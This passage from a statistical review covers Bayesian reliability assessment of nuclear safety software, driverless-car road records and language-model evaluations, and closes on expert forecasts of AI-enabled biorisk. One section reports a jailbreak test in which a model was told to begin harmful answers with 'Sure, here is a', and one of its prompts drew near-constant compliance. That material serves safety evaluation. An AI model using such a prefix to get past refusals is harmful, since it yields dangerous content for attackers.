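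The study was meant to test whether the method is feasible, and the NRC calls it "inappropriate" to use the results for regulatory decisions. The research team had incomplete knowledge of both systems and little data, partly because companies keep development records private. The person who scored LOCS was a user of the system, not a developer. The Korean expert had worked on the prototype, which went through a less rigorous process than the final product. The team had no installation data for the prototype, so it assumed medium scores.

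### Where the estimates came from

The mean failure probability for LOCS is only 9% above the average that the researchers took from the operating records of similar systems, and for the Korean prototype it is 72% above. All the indicators and tables therefore moved the estimates by less than a factor of two from that average. Errors in the defect tables also tend to cancel out. If the experts had doubled every defect density, the typical program would also have had about twice as many defects, the conversion factor would have halved, and the failure probabilities would have stayed roughly the same.

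An assessor can also judge the network's contribution by how many clean test runs would support the same bounds. Under a uniform prior, the 95% bound of 1 in 700 for LOCS would take about 2,100 clean runs, and the bound of 1 in 420 for the prototype would take about 1,250. Both are well below the 4,602 runs of the standard example. The network's estimates used reports of defects found during development, but no count of demands that either system had handled correctly, so an assessor could treat the estimates as priors and update them with such a count.

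The experts' disagreement is clearer in the defect counts. *Bayesian Belief Network Model Quantification Using Distribution-Based Node Probability* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a journal paper on the same project, gives two experts' estimates of what share of requirements defects an adequate checking team would find in a small program. One estimated 68% (range 47% to 89%) and the other 87% (range 82% to 92%). The network estimates that the developers of LOCS introduced about 16 defects in this phase, so about five would remain by the first expert's central estimate and two by the second's. After combining all the experts' estimates and updating on the industry data, the network estimated that 3.3 would remain.

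The researchers also reran the network without the two most divergent opinions on each kind of table and traced the effect on the estimated defects remaining in both systems. The experts split into a high group and a low group on the chance of catching defects from earlier phases, so the researchers ran the network separately for each group. This separation is useful because an average across the two groups may not match any expert's view. But an outlying expert is not necessarily wrong, and dropping one makes the remaining opinions look more certain without adding any evidence.

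Some of the network's apparent certainty comes from its structure. For the checking of LOCS during implementation, the expert scored nine indicators medium and nine low, and the network gave a 97% probability that the quality was low. The probability is that high only because the network treats the 18 scores as independent pieces of evidence given the quality. The experts in the first round had warned that indicators depend on one another, and one careless manager could lower several scores at once.

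Measuring size also required judgement. The researchers had only the length of the Korean program and converted it to function points with published ratios, which gave anything from 42 to 120. Across that range, the estimate of remaining defects rises from 7.4 to 30. It rises proportionally more than the size because 120 function points puts the software in the network's medium category for complexity, where checkers find a smaller share of defects.

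All of these weaknesses are visible because building the network meant writing its assumptions down. A critic can replace one expert's figure in the table for a single phase and see what changes, whereas a critic of the Sizewell B decision could say only that the experts had been too confident or too cautious. This makes safety easier to argue about, but it does not supply missing evidence. The data updated only the tables for defect density and for catching defects in the phase where they arose. The tables for all 125 indicators, and for catching defects from earlier phases, remained expert opinion.

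### What a trained model lacks

A developer of a language model could not fill in this network. Function points require a list of a program's inputs, outputs and tasks, but a language model accepts any text and its users decide what to ask of it. Defects in a protection program are introduced at some stage of development, and engineers can find, correct and count them. A language model learns its behaviour from data, so a harmful answer usually has no faulty line of code behind it, and further training to prevent that answer may change others. Without a count of defects, the developer has nothing to carry from one phase to the next or to multiply by a conversion factor. Many of the indicators also have no equivalent, because there are no written requirements to trace the model's behaviour back to.

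The conversion factor would also be hard to use for language models. It relied on thousands of demands on systems that do the same narrow job as the one under assessment, under conditions that engineers understand well. An earlier language model has different abilities from the one under assessment and perhaps different users, so an expert would have to judge how far its records apply.

The graph can still be useful, as it is in networks for AI misuse, which model how an attack might proceed instead of how developers built the software. Littlewood and Wright's network applies most directly to AI evaluation, since it needs no defect counts. An evaluator can ask how likely the grader is to be wrong, how likely the developers are to have misunderstood what safe behaviour requires, and how much more likely one mistake makes the other. She can test the grader on known failures, but she would probably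 have to rely on judgement for the link between the two mistakes.

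## Road-test data and prior confidence in driverless cars

Developers can count a driverless car's miles and crashes, even though nobody can count the defects in its learned software. One company now has data from hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

### How many miles a claim needs

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to show their safety through test-driving alone. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Cars with the same rate would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a death-free record over that distance would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Stricter claims, or a record that includes deaths, require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock's estimates range from hundreds of millions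 to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of the time decades or centuries to drive. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) redid the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They imagine an assessor who is 90% confident that the developers have met their goal of making the cars 100 times safer than human drivers. She is also certain that the cars' fatality rate is at least one death per million billion miles, since a tyre or an engine can always fail.

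If an expert is 90% confident that driverless cars meet a safety goal, the worst prior for a record without deaths puts that 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human fatality rate. Her odds that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers then start at 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, she needs a record that is only 2.1 times as probable for the safe cars as for the others. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. If she starts with 10% confidence in the goal, the record has to multiply her odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. If she starts with roughly even odds, she needs about 275 million.

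The shorter test is weak, because cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of passing it. It is long enough only because the assessor was nearly convinced beforehand. If her initial confidence were 95%, she would need no test miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such prior confidence could come from a simple, conventionally verified subsystem that can stop the car, provided that similar subsystems have a good record. They accept that nobody has yet shown how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the reliability people want from driverless cars. Vehicles with modest reliability targets, such as those on farms or industrial sites, are easier to assess. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs about 830 failure-free miles to support the claim, compared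 with about 3,000 under the classical method.

### After a death

One death changes these figures completely. The formula that Zhao and colleagues derived gives the following distances for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers:

| Deaths so far | Uniform prior | CBI, 90% confident in the goal | CBI, 10% confident in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 275 million miles | 69 million | 476 million |
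| One | 435 million miles | 1.6 billion | 2.0 billion |

The worst prior now puts the assessor's 90% on the lowest rate she considers possible, one death in a million billion miles. Cars that safe would almost never have caused a death, so the death is strong evidence against that rate, and her favourable prior adds little to her confidence in the cars.

The lowest possible death rate had almost no effect when the record contained no deaths, but it matters a great deal after one. If the assessor raises it to one death per trillion miles, the number of miles falls from 1.6 billion to about 920 million. Zhao and colleagues chose their value for illustration, so an assessor who expects any crashes should justify her choice of lowest rate as carefully as the goal.

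Zhao and colleagues give an example of a long road-test record that includes 43 deaths. To support a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires 79 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference as serving public safety. But most of the extra miles guard against the belief that the cars were probably almost incapable of killing anyone, which few assessors would hold after 43 deaths.

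### Cautious methods that give optimistic answers

Zhao and colleagues show that in road tests, too, it is dangerous to reuse the worst prior for one claim when assessing another. Suppose the 90% assessor has seen 10 million clean miles. The prior that makes a death on the next mile most likely would give her 96% confidence that the cars match human drivers, but her stated beliefs support only 91%. The reverse mistake is worse, because the prior that gives the least confidence that the cars match human drivers puts the chance of a death on the next mile at about 1.1 in a billion, while her beliefs allow a chance as high as 4.0 in a billion.

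Because deaths are rare, some analysts look at *disengagements*, when a human safety driver takes over or the car gives up control. These have become less frequent over time. Zhao and colleagues fitted forecasting models to 51 months of disengagement reports from the robotaxi company Waymo. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety. Safety drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, and sometimes miss a danger and avoid harm only by luck. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements can become rarer partly because drivers miss more dangers. A developer whose reputation depends on the count also has a reason to discourage takeovers.

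A trend also describes past updates, but an assessor needs to know about the latest one. A single bad update could sharply raise the crash rate, and the forecast would not change until the car began to fail. Zhao and colleagues think these forecasts might still help set a prior. Analysts would first have to remove the spurious takeovers from the data and show that the model's predictions made with 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time, which they have rarely checked.

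### From one city or version to the next

Developers keep updating their cars and moving them to new cities. Strictly speaking, each change starts a new road-test record. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the death rates before and after a change as two unknown quantities, linked by the assessor's confidence that the change did not raise the rate. The mathematics is the same for a new city and a new version of the car.

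Suppose the cars have driven 69 million clean miles in City A. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for them, she needs no more miles. If she is 99% sure, she needs another 19 million clean miles in City B. If she is 80% sure, she needs 170 million, which is more than the 69 million she would need if she ignored City A and were 90% confident that the cars meet the goal in City B.

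A very long clean record in City A can even lower confidence in City B. If the assessor is 99% confident in the comparison and the cars have driven 50 billion clean miles in A and none in B, the worst-case confidence in B is only 28%. The assessor's 1% doubt may apply entirely to the case in which the cars are almost perfect in A but no better than human drivers in B. Each clean mile in A makes it more probable that the cars are almost perfect there, which also makes this case more probable.

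A simpler approach is to use the old system's distribution as the prior for its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020) that this can be optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the replacement is no worse. In one of their examples, the assessor's belief about the old system is Beta(0.9, 900), with a mean of about one failure in 1,000 uses. The replacement then passes 100,000 test runs. Updating the old distribution gives a failure probability of about 1 in 112,000, but if the assessor is certain only that the replacement is no worse, the probability could be as high as about 1 in 38,000.

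The replacement may have improved only in the cases where the old system was bad. If the old system failed once in 300 uses, the new one might fail once in 4,200. A test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly reveal a failure in the old system, but the new one would have a 9% chance of passing. An improvement can make failures harder to detect, and a prior copied from the old system leaves out this possibility.

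Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, asked what evidence could justify *confidence in improvement*, the probability that the new situation is no worse than the old. Engineers may have fixed known faults, used better development methods, added an independent safety monitor, or tested the system under harder conditions than it will face in use. Any of these reasons can fail (bug fixes, for example, sometimes introduce new bugs), so the probability should reflect how often similar changes have backfired. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of engineers who reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it.

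The exact wording of the belief matters too. An assessor might say that a system built by better methods has a 95% chance of being at least as safe as one built by older methods. That can be true even if the old system is unusually good for its type, in which case the new one may well be worse. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022), the assessor makes a stronger statement, called *unconditional improvement*: whatever the old system's true failure probability, there is a 95% chance that the new one's is no higher.

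Under this condition, more good data on the old version never reduces confidence in the new one, but it can raise that confidence only up to a limit. If the assessor is 90% confident that each version meets the goal and 99% confident in unconditional improvement, a very long clean record for the old version brings her worst-case confidence in the new one close to 99%. To reach 99.9% in the comparison with human drivers, the new version then needs about 214 million clean miles of its own, rather than about 436 million without the old record.

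### What a new AI model would need

A developer could apply the same reasoning to a new version of a language model, but only under demanding conditions. The new version would have to face the same mix of uses as the old one, or an easier mix, and graders would have to define and detect failures the same way for both. The first condition may fail if users give a more capable model harder tasks.

The improvement would also have to concern the failure in question. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a change made to improve a car's performance need not improve its safety. Likewise, retraining a model to write better code need not make it safer. The closest match to unconditional improvement is to leave the model unchanged and add a filter that can only block its outputs. If blocking an answer is never harmful and users don't change their behaviour, the filter can't cause new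 failures. Retraining can create new failures even if it removes common ones. If the old model was exceptionally safe partly by luck, its successor is also less likely to match it.

Finally, the developer would need a record of earlier updates to support the stated confidence. If 50 comparable updates had all left the failure probability the same or lower, a uniform prior would give a 98% chance that the next one does too. If one of 20 had raised it, the chance would be 91%. When failures are rare, though, checking whether a single update raised the failure probability could take as much testing as assessing the new model from scratch.

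### One failure rate for every road

All these calculations use a single failure rate per mile for each car. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that a mile on a quiet motorway and a mile in city traffic carry different risks, so a clean record may only show that the testers chose easy roads. He proposes a multivariate model, with a separate prior for the accident probability in each road condition and another for the mix of conditions.

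In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles between them without an accident:

| Road condition | Expected share of driving before | Accident probability per mile before | Clean miles | Accident probability per mile after | Expected share of driving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.66% | 127 | 0.47% | 23% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% | 123 | 0.22% | 22% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.13% | 109 | 0.12% | 25% |
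| 4 | 30% | 0.20% | 76 | 0.19% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.25% | 65 | 0.21% | 13% |

The estimated accident probability falls in every condition, but the overall probability rises from 0.229% to 0.245% because the cars spent more time than expected in the most dangerous condition. Confidence that the overall probability is below 0.3% falls from 82% to 76%. In a single-rate model with the same starting distribution, that confidence rises from 82% to 91%.

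This result depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. Popov gave his initial estimate of the mix a weight of only 100 miles, so the 500 test miles largely replaced it. If the testers deliberately chose difficult roads, the test miles would not be evidence of where customers will drive, and the original mix should stand, which would lower the average to 0.195%. The case for separate rates is strong either way, but an assessor has to know why the testers chose those roads.

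Popov also reports that CBI gives 93% in this example, and concludes that it is not reliably conservative. CBI can't give a higher figure than a complete prior that satisfies the same stated belief, so a result above 91% suggests a mistake. His calculation places all of the initial 82% confidence in a rate below 0.3% at 0.1%, although his own prior gives only a 3% chance of a rate that low. With the 82% placed correctly, the CBI result stays at 82%. This is still higher than the multivariate model's 76%, so the objection to using a single rate holds, but the example no longer supports the claim that CBI is less cautious than an ordinary single-rate prior.

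The multivariate model treats driving conditions as unrelated, so a clean mile in rain provides no evidence about driving in sunshine. Popov acknowledges that this assumption is questionable too. A single-rate model instead treats a mile anywhere as equally informative about every road. The conditions are probably partly related, since one fault in a car's vision system could cause crashes in several of them.

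### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives most, was 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Its rate of crashes involving a serious injury or a death was 95% lower.

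The distance is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated driverless cars would need to drive without a death. But Waymo drove that distance after putting driverless cars on public roads, so Kalra and Paddock's objection to relying on test-driving before release still stands.

Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. No reasonable prior could reverse that result. If crashes are independent, the record is more than 10⁶⁰ times as probable at the observed rate as at half the human rate. Errors in the comparison matter more than the prior. For example, Waymo increases the human figure because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about three quarters.

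Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, but this is only a rough comparison because that rate includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo has had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, so probably between zero and three were fatal.

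Suppose a sceptic starts by expecting the cars to be exactly as dangerous as human drivers. If she gives that belief the weight of ten crashes, she adds ten to both the number of crashes observed and the number expected of human drivers, and compares the totals. The table shows the reduction in crashes she would estimate with a prior worth one, ten or 100 crashes.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars | Prior worth 1 crash | Prior worth 10 | Prior worth 100 |
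|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 81% | 75% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 93% | 81% | 35% |
| Death, if none occurred | 3 | 0 | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| Death, if three occurred | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A prior with the weight of ten crashes barely changes the estimate for injuries but largely determines the estimate for deaths. For deaths, this prior is very strong, equivalent to about 900 million miles of driving at the human rate. If there had been no deaths, the assessor who was 90% confident that the cars met the engineering goal would be 99.4% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. After a single death, her worst-case confidence would be about 0.002%.

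An assessor could try to estimate the reduction in deaths by assuming that deaths fall by the same proportion as injuries. The drop in serious crashes makes a large reduction in deaths plausible, as does a study in which Waymo simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. But human drivers had caused those crashes, and driverless cars may have rare fatal failures of a different kind.

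The pooled record also hides differences between places and software releases. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, but higher in Austin. Waymo's newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a later period and a different type of crash. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways.

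Waymo pools the miles driven by different software releases because separating them would weaken the statistics. The 82% figure therefore describes a mixture of past versions, weighted towards recent ones. Before deploying a new release, Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. To count the 271 million miles in favour of that release, an assessor would still have to state how confident she is that the update did not make the cars more dangerous.

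## Bayesian analyses of language-model test results

Waymo's 82% figure pools cities and software releases. People who test a language model on several kinds of task must also decide whether to pool their results. A pooled average can hide frequent failures on one kind of task, but if the analyst estimates each kind separately, the estimates for kinds with few runs depend heavily on the prior.

In a *hierarchical model*, each kind of task has its own failure rate, but the analyst assumes that all the rates come from one shared distribution, so results on one kind are also evidence about the others. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and they used it before there were chatbots. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used it to compare two classifiers across many datasets. Their estimates had smaller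 errors than the usual averages, which are calculated separately for each dataset.

### How sparse results borrow strength

Suppose an evaluator tests six kinds of request. Five have 200 runs each and failure rates between 2% and 6%. The sixth has only ten runs, three of which failed, so its raw failure rate is 30%. Let the shared distribution be a beta distribution with mean μ and a weight of ν runs. A kind of request that fails k times in n runs then has a posterior mean of

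(k + μν) / (n + ν)

This is the ordinary beta update, except that the other kinds of request have supplied the prior. If μ is 4%, the estimates are:

| Weight of the shared distribution | 3 failures in 10 runs | 12 failures in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6.0% |
| 5 runs | 21% | 6.0% |
| 50 runs | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 500 runs | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The pull usually helps, because the most extreme rates among small samples are often partly luck. It misleads when a kind of request with few runs really is different. If the sixth kind truly fails 30% of the time, an estimate of 8.3% is less than a third of the true rate. The data contain a sign of this difference, because with a weight of 50, a kind of request would fail three or more times in ten runs only 1.3% of the time.

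There is no such warning when the test record is clean. In the earlier example of long conversations with distressed users, three runs without a failure gave a mean failure probability of 20% under a uniform prior. Partial pooling with a weight of 50 would lower it to 3.8%, almost entirely because of tests on other kinds of request.

In a full hierarchical model, the analyst puts priors on μ and ν and updates them on all the results. But six failure rates provide little evidence about how much such rates vary, so the prior for ν can still determine how strong the pull is.

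### The HiBayES framework

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a general framework of this kind, developed at Britain's AI Security Institute. The framework can nest repeated runs within questions, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains. It adds effects together in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which keeps the resulting probabilities between 0 and 1.

They first applied the hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most were to reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was instead midway between the rates for the two domains. Neither figure would match a user's experience unless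 the user's tasks had the same mix of coding and reasoning.

The priors were generic, and the one for variation between domains assumed that their log-odds differ by roughly 0.1, which is the gap between success rates of 70% and 72%. The two domains actually differed by about 1.8. The estimates still stayed close to the raw rates because thousands of answers outweighed the prior. But when the success rate is near one half, a prior spread of 0.1 has as much influence as about 400 runs per domain. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, where this prior would pull the domains' estimates strongly together.

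A prior that is harmless on a benchmark can be badly wrong for rare failures. When Luettgau and colleagues compared two models, they used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall log-odds. This puts 95% probability on success rates between 12% and 88%, and only about a 1 in 400 billion probability on a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who reused this prior for a safety test and saw 4,602 runs without a failure would be about 21% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, compared with 99% under a uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative" and recommend checking what results a prior implies before using it, which would expose this problem.

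The comparison was between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The two models' intervals were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53% on DS-1000, a data-science coding benchmark, and 75% to 78% and 80% to 83% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Conventional t-tests found the same two differences, because with this many answers the choice of method hardly mattered. These intervals do not support the claim in the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web summary that the method revealed no meaningful differences in cases where t-tests had found significant ones.

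It mattered more for GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multi-step tasks for AI assistants. The team ran each task about ten times per model and setting, and on most tasks the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A simple binomial model treats those repeats as independent evidence about one success rate. Luettgau and colleagues instead gave each task its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and this model fitted the data better. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics competition and a test of tool use. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling. It also reports that hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

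### A range of priors instead of one

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents the HIP-LLM method. Within each domain, every benchmark's success rate comes from a beta distribution with mean μ and weight ν, as in the example of the six kinds of request. The mean has a beta prior with parameters a and b, and the weight has a gamma prior with parameters c and d. The analyst states an interval for each of these four parameters instead of a single value. Software calculates the posterior for many combinations of values (160 per domain in the main experiments) and reports the highest and lowest results.

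HIP-LLM also weights each benchmark and domain by its share of expected use. The researchers had no data on real use, so they substituted dataset sizes, which gave coding a weight of 15% and reasoning 85%. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H.

The weights can greatly affect a model's success rate. GPT-4o scored 91% on BoolQ but 55% on RACE-H, so its success rate in the reasoning domain is 87% if RACE-H questions make up a tenth of reasoning use and 59% if they make up nine tenths. For Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers the rate only from 89% to 85%. However, the published results for GPT-4o are inconsistent. With the dataset weights, its scores imply an overall success rate of about 68%, but the paper ranks it second and puts all four models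 at 80% or higher.

In simulations with 1,900 tasks, a known success rate of 58.6% and the correct usage weights, HIP-LLM's range of priors gave a slightly wider 90% interval than separate uniform priors. HIP-LLM's interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%, a width of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the uniform priors. The posterior median moved by less than one point across the whole range of priors. With ten times as many tasks, both intervals were under two points wide, but the medians reported for HIP-LLM in that case can't be right because they fall outside its interval.

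The range made little difference because none of the priors carried much weight. In the main experiments, c and d each took values from 1 to 25, so the expected weight of the prior never exceeded 25 runs, while the smallest benchmark had 257 tasks.

Experts could supply stronger beliefs. The paper gives the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90% in reasoning, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. It translates the expected success rate into values of a from 8 to 18 and values of b from 2 to 4. But those intervals also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives a mean of 67%, well below the assessor's range. The mistake is on the cautious side, but it shows how easily converting a belief into parameters can change it.

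HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance that the next several tasks all succeed. At success rates of 80% to 87% per task, ten tasks in a row all succeed about 11% to 25% of the time. The calculation assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents whose later tasks depend on earlier ones.

### Repeated runs and the weakest prompt

The average pass rate over prompts can be high even if one prompt nearly always gets a harmful answer. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt's pass rate an independent beta prior, run each prompt repeatedly and update the priors with the results. From the posteriors they calculate the average pass rate, the number of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a chosen threshold, and the lowest pass rate of any prompt.

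One study tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, instructing the model to begin each answer with "Sure, here is a". The model refused most of the requests almost every time. But there was a 90% probability that its refusal rate on the request it refused least often was below 2%. At that rate, an attacker using that prompt would almost always get a harmful answer. A single run of each prompt could have shown that the model sometimes complies, but not how reliably. On 27 GAIA questions, an agent built on another small OpenAI model passed 17 in a single run, but repeated runs suggested that only about six had a pass rate above 90%.

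For the refusal test, Kher and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior, because they weakly expected the model to refuse a given prompt either nearly always or nearly never. If the model never refused a prompt in 50 runs, the Jeffreys prior would give an 85% probability that the prompt's refusal rate is below 2%, and a uniform prior would give 64%, but the prompt would be a serious weakness under either prior.

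With only a few runs per prompt, the prior can determine the answer. Kher and colleagues compared five default priors, from Beta(1,1) to Beta(0.1,0.1), by how well they estimated the number of JailbreakBench prompts that the model refuses more than 95% of the time. Based on all the runs, that number was 95 out of 100. After five runs of each prompt, the average error was 60 prompts larger under the worst prior than under the best.

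The arithmetic for a single prompt explains the gap. After five refusals in five runs, the probability that the refusal rate exceeds 95% is 26% under Beta(1,1) and 89% under Beta(0.1,0.1). Across 95 such prompts, the expected number with refusal rates above 95% differs by about 60 between the two priors. After 50 refusals in 50 runs, the probability is 93% under Beta(1,1) and more than 99% under Beta(0.1,0.1), so the two results nearly agree.

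Estimates for the weakest prompt have a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts five times out of five. With independent uniform priors, there is still a 79% probability that it would refuse at least one of them less than half the time, even though it has never complied. Five refusals leave a small probability of this for each prompt, and these probabilities accumulate across the 100 prompts. Partial pooling would reduce this artificial pessimism, but it would also pull the estimate for a truly weak prompt towards those for the strong ones. Kher and colleagues leave pooling to future work.

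They also use the posterior to choose the next prompt, picking the one they expect to reduce uncertainty in the count the most. This took 43% to 44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks and fewer than half as many on a comparison of two chatbots. It did not reduce the number of runs on JailbreakBench at the 95% threshold, where nearly all the prompts behave alike.

### Default priors in place of expert beliefs

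Each of these three methods can incorporate expert beliefs, but none of the three teams elicited a prior from experts, instead using defaults or ranges they chose themselves. Two related tools don't elicit expert priors either. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives each question's results a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and lets evaluators reuse earlier evidence "when justified". *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) considers a Bayesian version of its method but settles on a frequentist one.

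Luettgau and colleagues suggest drawing on experience with earlier models from the same developer. This is reasonable if the evaluator has complete records. Published scores are riskier because the public often sees only the top few results, as Long points out in *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting*. An analyst who treated those results as typical would get a prior that overstates what most models can do.

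Asking a language model for a prior is quick, but asking for many answers may add little. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested such priors on small regression problems, not safety evaluations. The models' errors were correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, even between models from different companies, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

### From benchmark rates to severe harm

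With enough runs, these methods can measure quite precisely how often a model fails on the tasks in a test. The rate of severe harm in use also depends on quantities the tests did not measure. Suppose a model complies with the weakest JailbreakBench prompt 98% of the time and handles a billion queries a day. If one query in a million resembles that prompt, the model gives about 980 harmful answers a day. If one in 100 billion does, it gives about one every 100 days. The rate also depends on how many of those answers lead to real harm, which must be estimated for requests as different as a sexist email and instructions for tampering with voting machines, both of which are in JailbreakBench.

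Partial pooling can't supply the missing rate of severe harm in real use. None of these studies recorded any, so an analyst using partial pooling would have to assume that such harm follows the same distribution as wrong answers to coding problems and reading questions. The analyst couldn't check that assumption with benchmark results, however many runs they contained.

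## How experts changed their forecasts after seeing AI evaluations

Benchmarks do not measure the rate of severe harm, so someone has to judge what a benchmark result implies about that rate. Researchers have surveyed panels of experts on this question for biological weapons, asking them for the probability of a disaster with and without a particular evaluation result.

An *odds multiplier* is a forecaster's odds after seeing a result divided by her odds before seeing it. If she follows Bayes' rule, the multiplier equals the likelihood ratio she assigns to the result.

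### Forecasts that depend on a future result

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answer was 0.3%.

The respondents then considered thirteen capabilities that AI might reach by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. When the experts assumed AI had done this, their median forecast rose to 1.5%, multiplying the odds by about 5. The generalists gave similar answers.

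Most respondents did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

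The two medians are consistent only if the respondents thought the virology result unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the team, can give that result at most a 20% chance, because at any higher chance this scenario alone would contribute more than 0.3%. Once she learns that AI has matched the team, Bayes' rule requires her to raise her estimate to 1.5%, unless she has also learned something reassuring.

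A later survey shows no such change. At least four months after o3 matched the team, the institute asked a different panel about a slightly broader kind of disaster, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels differed. Some respondents may not have heard of o3's result, or may have decided that a test AI passed so early was a poor guide to danger. A forecaster who imagines AI passing the test by 2026 may also imagine unusually fast progress in everything else, and so assign a higher risk than the test result alone would justify.

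If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the experts' median forecast was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the test result. This is surprising because making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering test questions is. Respondents may have thought that AI with expert knowledge would create other dangers, or the difference may be noise, since each median comes from only 46 answers. In the influenza scenario, the median fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

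### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether language models help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group had access to the internet and leading language models, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without their safety classifiers.

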